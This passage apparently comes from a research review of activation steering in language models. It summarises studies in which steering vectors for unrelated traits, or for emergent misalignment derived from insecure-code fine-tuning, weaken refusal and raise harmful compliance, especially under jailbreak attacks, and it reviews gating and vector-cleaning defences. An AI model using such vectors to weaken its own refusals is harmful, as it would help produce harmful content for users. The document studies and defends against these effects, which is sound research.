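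It is also unclear whether these shifts would appear in written answers. Across the steered runs, Llama failed to give a valid answer to two thirds of the political questions, and Gemma to about a third. Siu and colleagues therefore scored this test by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Gao and colleagues had found that steering can change letter probabilities without changing what a model writes. These results are therefore weak evidence that steering changed the models' political opinions.

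Steering could improve one behaviour and worsen a closely related one. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another, and in Llama, two methods that improved moral judgement also made the model more biased. Methods with the same goal could have opposite side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, PCA also reduced contradictions of the source text, while CAA increased them. Side effects therefore depend on the vector and the model, and can't be predicted from the target behaviour alone.

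### Side effects among 67 behaviours

SteeringSafety has only a few steering goals. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour and tried five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a slope for each pair of behaviours, much as Tan and colleagues did for steerability.

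Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, though some changes exceeded one point in the smaller Gemma. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so these effects come from the specific directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

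About 64% of the variance in the side effects lay along a single axis, from terse answers to elaborate ones. For example, steering toward initiative also tended to make explanations deeper and answers less concise. A politeness vector could easily have similar side effects. Length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so cutting the answers to equal length would leave most of them.

Steering toward one behaviour often affected a second behaviour differently from how steering toward the second affected the first. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. Cosine similarity can't explain these opposite effects, because it is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering. In Ong and colleagues'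 tests, no measure of similarity between vectors explained more than 23% of the variation in side effects.

An invented example shows how the opposite signs can arise. Suppose the steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the one for admitting uncertainty is (0, 1). Suppose an answer's thoroughness equals the first number in the model's activation minus the second, and its admission of uncertainty equals their sum. Adding the thoroughness vector then raises both behaviours by 1, while adding the uncertainty vector raises admission of uncertainty by 1 but lowers thoroughness by 1. The two vectors are at right angles, so someone who checked only their cosine similarity would have expected no side effects.

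Ong and colleagues used this distinction between what causes a behaviour and what reveals it to forecast side effects without steering the model:

*predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W·vᵢ) · rⱼ*

Here *vᵢ* is the steering vector, *W* is a linear estimate of how the intervening layers transform it, and *rⱼ* is a probe that detects behaviour *j* in a later layer. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be strongest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast is accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test for first, but the tests are still necessary.

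All these scores depend on model judges. Two judges from different model families agreed closely, but blind human ratings matched the judge's ordering for only four of 15 behaviours. A reader could therefore notice quite a different number of side effects.

### Vectors for unrelated traits can change refusal

The side effect that matters most for safety is a change in how often a model answers harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. None of the traits was explicitly about refusal. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, which are not unusually high for CAA.

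Depending on the trait, steering raised the harmful compliance rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. These extremes occurred when simple attacks accompanied the harmful requests. On plain harmful requests, the rate usually changed by less than 15 points. Steering therefore seems to weaken a model's resistance to attacks more than its tendency to refuse plain harmful requests.

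Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised harmful compliance, perhaps because they make a model more accommodating. Surprisingly, steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

Li and colleagues found that a vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. They compared this similarity with the slope of harmful compliance against steering strength for each vector. Vectors that pointed toward refusal lowered compliance, and those that pointed away raised it. Under one kind of attack, the similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in the slopes in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen 3B, the smallest. Qwen 3B was less of an exception in the other tests, with 66% on plain requests and 88% under another attack.

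The relationship was steepest in the largest model, Qwen 32B. When that model was under attack, raising a vector's similarity to refusal by 0.1 lowered harmful compliance by an extra 19 points per unit of steering strength. On plain requests, the same increase lowered it by about 3 extra points, and there was no clear trend with model size.

Each of these fits uses only nine vectors, and a correlation doesn't establish that the overlap causes the effect. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the overlap from the vectors, which reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only about 15 to 25% in the models above 3 billion parameters. Most of the effect may remain because refusal involves more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, or because later layers turn the rest of the vector back into an effect on refusal.

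Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, across a much larger set of vectors. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues computed their vectors from answer letters and counted harmful answers, often under attack. Ong and colleagues computed theirs by contrasting prompts that encourage a behaviour with prompts that suppress it, and used a judge to score refusal on requests ranging from ambiguous to borderline. Low similarity is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe, although high similarity is still a good reason for concern.

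Li and colleagues also report that steering left general ability virtually unchanged, which would mean that the model wasn't simply broken. But in their own figures, MMLU accuracy changed by up to 8.5 points in Llama and 12.3 in Qwen 7B. On a trivia test, each Qwen model's score was the same to a tenth of a point at every setting shown, which would be surprising if the steering was active. The judge marked incomprehensible answers separately and found very few, which is stronger evidence that the model wasn't broken.

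### Vectors that induce broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* whether a steering vector could have the same effect.

They did not use a contrast set in the usual sense. They fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and ran it and the original model on identical prompts. The steering vector is the average difference:

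*v = average of (fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation)*

They then added this vector to the original model, whose weights stayed unchanged. To measure the result, they used 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. An answer counted only if one judgement found it harmful and another rated its coherence above 50 out of 100. With a steering strength of 3, the percentages of StrongREJECT requests that met both conditions were:

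| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, including on HEx-PHI. The steered models' answers also contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models' answers. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects, so the result isn't specific to code.

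The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because a steering strength of 1 adds the average change that fine-tuning made, while a strength of 3 adds three times as much. In a separate test of strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero at 5 doesn't show that the model was safe, because only four of the 313 answers were still coherent. The exact percentages should also be treated with some caution, since two tests of the same model with the same listed strength and layers gave 23.3% and 33.6%.

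As a control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on secure code, computed a vector in the same way and added it at a strength of 3. The steered model gave no harmful answers on either benchmark, and almost all its answers were coherent. This indicates that the content of the fine-tuning data matters. However, they did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so if fine-tuning on secure code changed the activations less, adding its vector was also a weaker intervention.

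"Broad misalignment" may be too strong a term for what Cao and colleagues measured. Both of their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a vector that simply weakened refusal could produce the same scores, even though the harmful answers span many subjects, from fraud to malware. Researchers originally identified emergent misalignment from answers to open-ended questions, and a model could show it while still refusing directly harmful requests. Testing the steered models on open-ended questions about people, power and values would help to distinguish broad misalignment from weakened refusal.

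Most people who steer for politeness or against toxicity build their vectors from contrasting texts. In the work on tone, the closest to an exception is Causal-Steer, which got its formality vectors by comparing a model with and without a small trained add-on. Such a vector contains everything the training changed, including changes nobody intended, so its effect on refusal is worth testing even if the training examples look harmless.

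### Whether small strengths avoid the effects

Steering at lower strengths reduces side effects. When Siu and colleagues stopped rejecting settings that strongly affected ordinary prompts, entanglement (unintended change in other behaviours) often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. In Cao and colleagues' test, harmful answers were almost absent at a steering strength of 1.

Lowering the strength also reduces the intended effect. Ong and colleagues found that side effects grew roughly in proportion to strength within the range that kept the text intact. Suppose a vector raises politeness by 1 point and lowers directness by 0.4. Halving its strength would raise politeness by 0.5 and lower directness by 0.2, so the loss of directness per point of politeness would stay the same. Lowering the strength improves this ratio only if the side effect grows faster with strength than the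 intended effect does.

Harmful compliance may rise disproportionately with steering strength. In Cao and colleagues' test, it rose from 0.3% to 37.4% while the strength rose only two and a half times. A model can keep refusing under weak steering and then comply when the steering is stronger. That would also explain why Li and colleagues saw much bigger effects under attack, where some models were already closer to answering. A strength that looks safe on plain requests could therefore be unsafe under attack.

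*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how abruptly a model's behaviour responds to slight changes in a CAA vector. Along a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes caused large, erratic swings that varied from one input to the next. Steering along these directions moved 53 to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the test. Removing the sharp part of a typical vector shortened the vector by less than 3%. The paper is mainly about the target behaviour and doesn't show that sharp directions cause side effects, but it does show that a vector's length is an incomplete measure of its risk. None of these studies establishes a steering strength that is safe in general.

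### Whether better contrast sets avoid them

The best evidence that the examples used to compute a vector matter comes from vectors meant to make a model more helpful. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors computed entirely from harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests. Some of these vectors were meant only to reduce refusals of harmless requests or to make the model follow a format. In a preliminary study, computing the vector from both harmless and harmful prompts weakened the effect without making the model less useful on harmless tasks.

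This suggests that at least part of the problem comes from examples missing from the contrast set. If every request in the set is harmless, the examples don't distinguish "comply with this request" from "comply with any request", and the vector may capture the second. Including harmful requests that the model properly refuses can help separate the two. For politeness, the equivalent would be including polite refusals among the polite examples.

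Better examples probably can't remove every side effect. Ong and colleagues' opposite-signed pairs suggest that later layers connect behaviours in ways that can't be seen from the vectors, and those layers would still act on the effects of a cleaner vector. Their study used only one contrast set per behaviour, so it can't show how many of the side effects came from confounds. Siu and colleagues changed the prompt format, the method and the steered tokens together, so their results can't separate these causes either.

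To test whether side effects come from confounds in the examples or from the model itself, one could vary only the examples and keep the behaviour, model and layer fixed. For politeness, one could compute one vector from ordinary polite and rude replies, another from replies matched for length and agreement, and a third from matched replies that include refusals. One would then adjust the steering strengths until readers rate the three sets of answers as equally polite, and compare harmful compliance, over-refusal, sycophancy and accuracy. If the matched vectors had much smaller side effects, confounds would be the main cause, but if all three had similar side effects, the cause would more likely lie in the model.

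For now, a steered model needs its own safety tests, including tests under attack. *Steering Externalities* recommends repeating these tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. For a politeness vector, that means checking refusal behaviour too, even though the vector isn't meant to change it.

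## Limiting side effects by steering selectively

The two main ways to reduce a vector's side effects are to apply it only where it is needed and to clean it by removing the harmful part. Conditional steering, which uses a detector to decide when to apply the vector, suits refusal and toxicity because most requests don't call for refusal and most text isn't toxic. It helps less with a politeness vector that should change every reply, so cleaning is more promising there.

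### Switching the vector on at a threshold

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used two vectors. The behaviour vector *v* makes the model refuse, while the condition vector *c* detects the requests that it should refuse. The steering equation gains a switch, *f*:

*h′ = h + f·a·v*

The switch is 1 if the cosine similarity between the activation *h* and its projection onto *c* is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If *c* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so steering would be on with a threshold of 0.5. An activation of (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, because its projection is (−3, 0). The similarity therefore measures how closely the activation aligns with the line through *c*, in either direction.

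At some layers the harmful requests have the lower scores, and the switch then has to turn on below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues checked layer 7 and steered when the score was under 0.048. (The real method also applies a squashing function, tanh, to the projection.)

The condition vector comes from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and as many everyday instructions. The behaviour vector comes from the same everyday instructions, followed by either the start of a refusal or the start of an answer, which keeps refusal separate from harmfulness. A search then chose the layer, threshold and direction of the comparison.

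In tests on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones, ungated steering made seven models refuse more of both. With the switch, refusals rose on the harmful requests and stayed about the same on the harmless ones. The switch can also combine conditions, such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or adult content". Reversing the comparison gives rules such as "refuse unless the request is about legal advice".

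The switch is set once for the whole answer. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the published code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If a request looks harmless but the answer turns harmful, the steering never starts.

The switch can also turn on by mistake. In *AlphaSteer*'s experiments with conditional activation steering, all three models scored zero on two sets of maths problems because the detector misclassified the problems as harmful and the models refused to answer. Better tuning might have prevented this. In a later test by another group, the same method barely changed MMLU scores in two of three models.

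### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer has no switch. It learns a matrix, *Δ*, that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

*h′ = h + a·Δ·h*

The product *Δ·h* should be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. AlphaSteer meets the first requirement by constraining *Δ* to respond only to the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. The product is then zero for every harmless activation.

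If a model's activations have only two numbers and the harmless ones are (2, 0) and (5, 0), their null space is the second axis, because their second number is always 0. If a harmful request gives (3, 2) and the refusal vector is (4, 0), a suitable *Δ* doubles the second number, puts the result in the first position and sets the second to 0. It maps (3, 2) to (4, 0), the refusal vector, and (5, 0) to (0, 0), so the harmless activation isn't pushed. It maps (3, 1) to (2, 0), which is half the refusal vector.

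Real activations of harmless requests vary at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space may be empty. AlphaSteer therefore treats the directions in which they vary least as if they were empty. It builds a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of an activation in those directions, writes *Δ* as *M·P*, and finds *M* by minimising

*‖M·P·H − R‖ + c·‖M·P‖*

Here the columns of *H* are harmful activations, every column of *R* is the refusal vector, and *c* sets a penalty that discourages overfitting.

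In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, averaged over seven kinds of attack. The second is the average score on four tests of usefulness, including the two sets of maths problems and the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6% / 77.6 | 24.7% / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% / 19.7 | 99.4% / 2.4 |
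| Conditional activation steering | 67.3% / 30.1 | 73.0% / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% / 75.9 | 98.2% / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer produced nearly as many refusals as the ungated vector and reduced usefulness by less than two points. Its protection of harmless requests depends on the sample used to build it, so a new kind of harmless request may be steered if its activation has a component in a direction the sample didn't cover. Conversely, a harmful request whose activation lies entirely in the harmless directions isn't steered. Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaSteer refused at least 92% of requests under six of the attacks but only 63% under the seventh. AlphaSteer's effect on reasoning models and much larger models is unknown.

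### Setting the strength for each token

A single insult in a long answer doesn't justify steering every word. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore let the strength vary from token to token. Their method, DSAS, works with many kinds of steering. With a CAA vector it becomes

*h′ = h + g·a·v, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))*

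A logistic detector computes the gate *g* by turning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a value between 0 and 1. At a strength of 2, a token with a gate of 0.9 receives 1.8 times the vector, and one with a gate of 0.1 receives 0.2 times.

Each steered layer has its own detector. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the detectors on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, after reducing the activations to five principal components. They averaged the activations over each sentence, because nobody had labelled which words were toxic. The gate slowed text generation by about 2 to 6% compared with plain CAA.

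To compare methods fairly, they set a fixed quality budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and the MMLU score could fall by at most 3% of its original value. Within those limits, they reported the lowest toxicity that each method reached on a separate set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Each cell gives toxicity, with perplexity and MMLU in brackets:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
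|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% (13.65, 60.8) | 18.5% (14.81, 53.1) | 29.4% (10.66, 74.2) |
| CAA | 13.7% (14.27, 60.0) | 4.5% (15.52, 51.8) | 14.2% (11.12, 73.1) |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% (14.16, 59.8) | 3.5% (14.78, 51.8) | 9.8% (11.02, 73.0) |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5% (14.28, 59.1) | 14.1% (14.83, 53.1) | 11.1% (11.12, 74.3) |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% (14.19, 60.0) | 6.9% (15.33, 52.9) | 16.3% (11.08, 72.7) |
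| MERA | 13.2% (13.97, 59.3) | 4.6% (14.87, 52.2) | 15.3% (11.00, 72.1) |

Gating removed about a third of the toxicity that plain CAA left in the two Qwen models, with slightly lower perplexity and nearly the same MMLU score. The gain was smaller in Gemma, where plain CAA already worked well. Conditional activation steering did poorly in Gemma because its switch rarely turned on. MERA, which scales each correction by how far an activation lies on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary, performed similarly to plain CAA in all three models.

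DSAS also improved a stronger method, LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift each number in the activations. In the smaller Qwen, LinEAS alone left 9.8% of the text toxic, and adding DSAS cut this to 4.0%.

The comparison favours DSAS in one respect, because 32 examples per group are very few for AlphaSteer, which has to learn a whole matrix with millions of values in models of this size. AlphaSteer did worse than plain CAA in two of the three models, which may reflect the shortage of data more than a flaw in the null-space idea. The figures also slightly overstate how well every method works, because the researchers picked each method's best setting by its score on the test prompts.

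DSAS usually needs a higher nominal strength than ungated steering. A toxic sentence contains many harmless words, so averaging over the sentence understates how different its toxic words are. In Gemma, the tokens the detector flagged as toxic were on average 2.84 times as far from the harmless tokens as the sentence averages were from each other. A strength of 1 would therefore move a toxic token only about a third of the way to the harmless ones.

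### Steering only some numbers in the activation

DSAS still adds the whole vector, scaled up or down. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which of the activation's numbers to change. GAPS adds two checks to an existing gate, and a number changes only if it passes both:

1. Before steering begins, a separability check keeps the numbers that differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples. It uses the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one, which is 0.5 for a useless number. With 700 examples in each group, this probability must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61.
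2. At each token, a posterior check compares the number's current value with two bell curves fitted to the toxic and non-toxic examples. The number changes only if the toxic curve makes its value more likely.

Suppose one number averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. The posterior check then allows steering only when the number is above 2.5, the midpoint, so a value of 4 gets the full correction and a value of 1 doesn't change. This avoids the overshoot of plain subtraction.

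In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS, within a fixed limit on the loss of fluency and knowledge. GAPS also improved conditional activation steering, where Fereidouni and colleagues tested each check separately:

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional activation steering | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| With the separability check | 2.78% | 3.20% |
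| With the posterior check | 3.06% | 2.16% |
| With both (GAPS) | 2.14% | 2.12% |

They attribute most of the gain to the posterior check. That fits the Qwen column, but in Gemma the separability check helped slightly more.

GAPS can work even if no single activation dimension represents toxicity, because a direction spread across thousands of dimensions shifts many of them slightly, and GAPS only needs the shift to be detectable. Leaving dimensions out changes the vector's direction, so a gated vector could have side effects that the full one lacks. The capability checks covered only perplexity and MMLU, so they would not detect a change in refusal or honesty.

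### When the detector is wrong

All these methods depend on recognising where steering is needed. The DSAS detectors classified 76 to 80% of 600 new comments correctly, depending on the model. Given a random toxic word and a random harmless one from toxic comments, they ranked the toxic word higher about 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A gradual gate limits the damage from uncertainty because it can steer at partial strength, which an on–off switch cannot do. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate settled near 0.5 everywhere and the method behaved like plain CAA at half strength. But a gradual gate can still give wrong values close to 0 or 1, for instance if all the toxic examples in its training data contained swearwords.

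In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. They began with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful purpose and 10 harmless prompts that resembled it, five that kept its structure and five that reused its alarming words. A good method should make the model refuse the variants and answer the harmless prompts.

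They applied this test to ungated steering, conditional activation steering, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which sets its steering strength according to a measure of harmfulness. Methods that blocked the harmful variants well could still refuse many of the harmless lookalikes, even when MMLU scores barely changed. A good MMLU score is weak evidence that a gate is precise, because few MMLU questions look like dangerous requests.

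Unmatched examples may explain some of these mistakes, since alarming vocabulary alone separates harmful requests from random everyday instructions quite well. For refusal, missing a harmful request and blocking a harmless one also have very different consequences, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to choose the threshold.

### Removing the damaging part of the vector

A steering vector for an unrelated trait can make a model answer more harmful requests, and subtracting the vector's overlap with the known refusal direction only partly reverses this. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering (CAST), is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which is usually abbreviated the same way.

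One method subtracts the steering vector *v*'s component along the learned direction *r*, as one would for a known confound, then rescales the remainder to the original length of *v*. If *v* is (3, 4) and *r* is (0, 1), removing the component along *r* leaves (3, 0), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (5, 0).

Finding *r* is a constrained optimisation, which means improving one quantity while keeping others within limits. The quantity to improve is refusal of harmful requests. The cleaned vector must also have nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour as the original, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it does without steering. The method minimises

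*loss of refusal + λ₁·(change in intended effect − tolerance) + λ₂·(increase in false refusals)*

The weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* each increase while the quantity they limit is above its limit and decrease when it is below, so nobody has to balance the three aims by hand.

Li and Kasneci measure the loss of refusal by comparing the probabilities of typical refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", over the first four tokens of the answer. For one such word, with probability *p* in the unsteered model and *q* in the steered one, the loss is *p·log(p/q)*. If steering lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss is 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the loss is −0.09. The optimisation can therefore reduce the loss by making the model refuse harmful requests more than the unsteered model does.

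They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness at a strength of 1. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate over the three behaviours and seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with attacks. The worst single case is in brackets:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
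| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction undid almost half of the increase in harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-14B, but only about a seventh in the other two models. Removing the learned direction brought harmful compliance below its unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to that level in Llama. The improvement carried over to three kinds of attack that the optimisation had not used.

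The cleaned vectors mostly preserved the intended effects. On average, their effect was 105% of the original in the smaller Qwen, 88% in the larger one and 113% in Llama. Li and Kasneci suggest that the effect increased in some cases because the damaging part had been working against it. Stretching the cleaned vector could also explain some of the increase, because it enlarges whatever remains.

Cleaning the vectors hardly changed refusals of everyday instructions. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the cleaned vectors raised refusals by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. Both limits were necessary to keep this increase small. For corrigibility in Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, and dropping both limits raised them by 50.

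The results for negative strengths suggest that cleaning does more than remove a damaging component. In the smaller Qwen, the original vectors generally lowered harmful compliance under attack when subtracted and raised it when added. The cleaned vectors lowered it whether they were added or subtracted. A simple push toward refusal is unlikely to explain this, since reversing the vector should reverse the push. The cleaned vectors may instead disrupt the attacks, which would still be useful but might not work against attacks of a different design.

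### Whether a cleaned vector is safe for other uses

The main tests cover only three behaviours, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer. They tested three more (sycophancy, short-sightedness and conciseness) only in the smaller Qwen model. Conciseness is the closest of these to a change in tone. Its original vector raised average harmful compliance by 8.0 points, and the cleaned one lowered it by 12.3 while keeping answers just as short. This result is encouraging for steering politeness, but a politeness vector may well have a different damaging component.

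The learned directions differ between behaviours, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Steering with the original sycophancy vector raised harmful compliance 10.6 points above the unsteered level. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for the three main behaviours and removed the result from the sycophancy vector, the increase fell to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought harmful compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Each new vector therefore needs its own optimisation, which takes about 90 minutes on one powerful graphics processor for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model.

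Cleaned vectors can still increase harmful compliance at higher strengths. Averaged over the three main behaviours, the increase over the unsteered level was at most 4.6 points at strengths up to 1.5. But for corrigibility in Llama, the cleaned vector raised harmful compliance by 12.5 points under one attack at a strength of 1.5, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

Cleaning also doesn't repair damage that wasn't measured during the optimisation. Adding the original corrigibility vector lowered Llama's score on school maths problems by 6.8 points, and adding the cleaned one lowered it by 6.7. Likewise, a cleaned politeness vector could stop affecting refusal but still make answers longer or more flattering, unless the optimisation also limited length and flattery.
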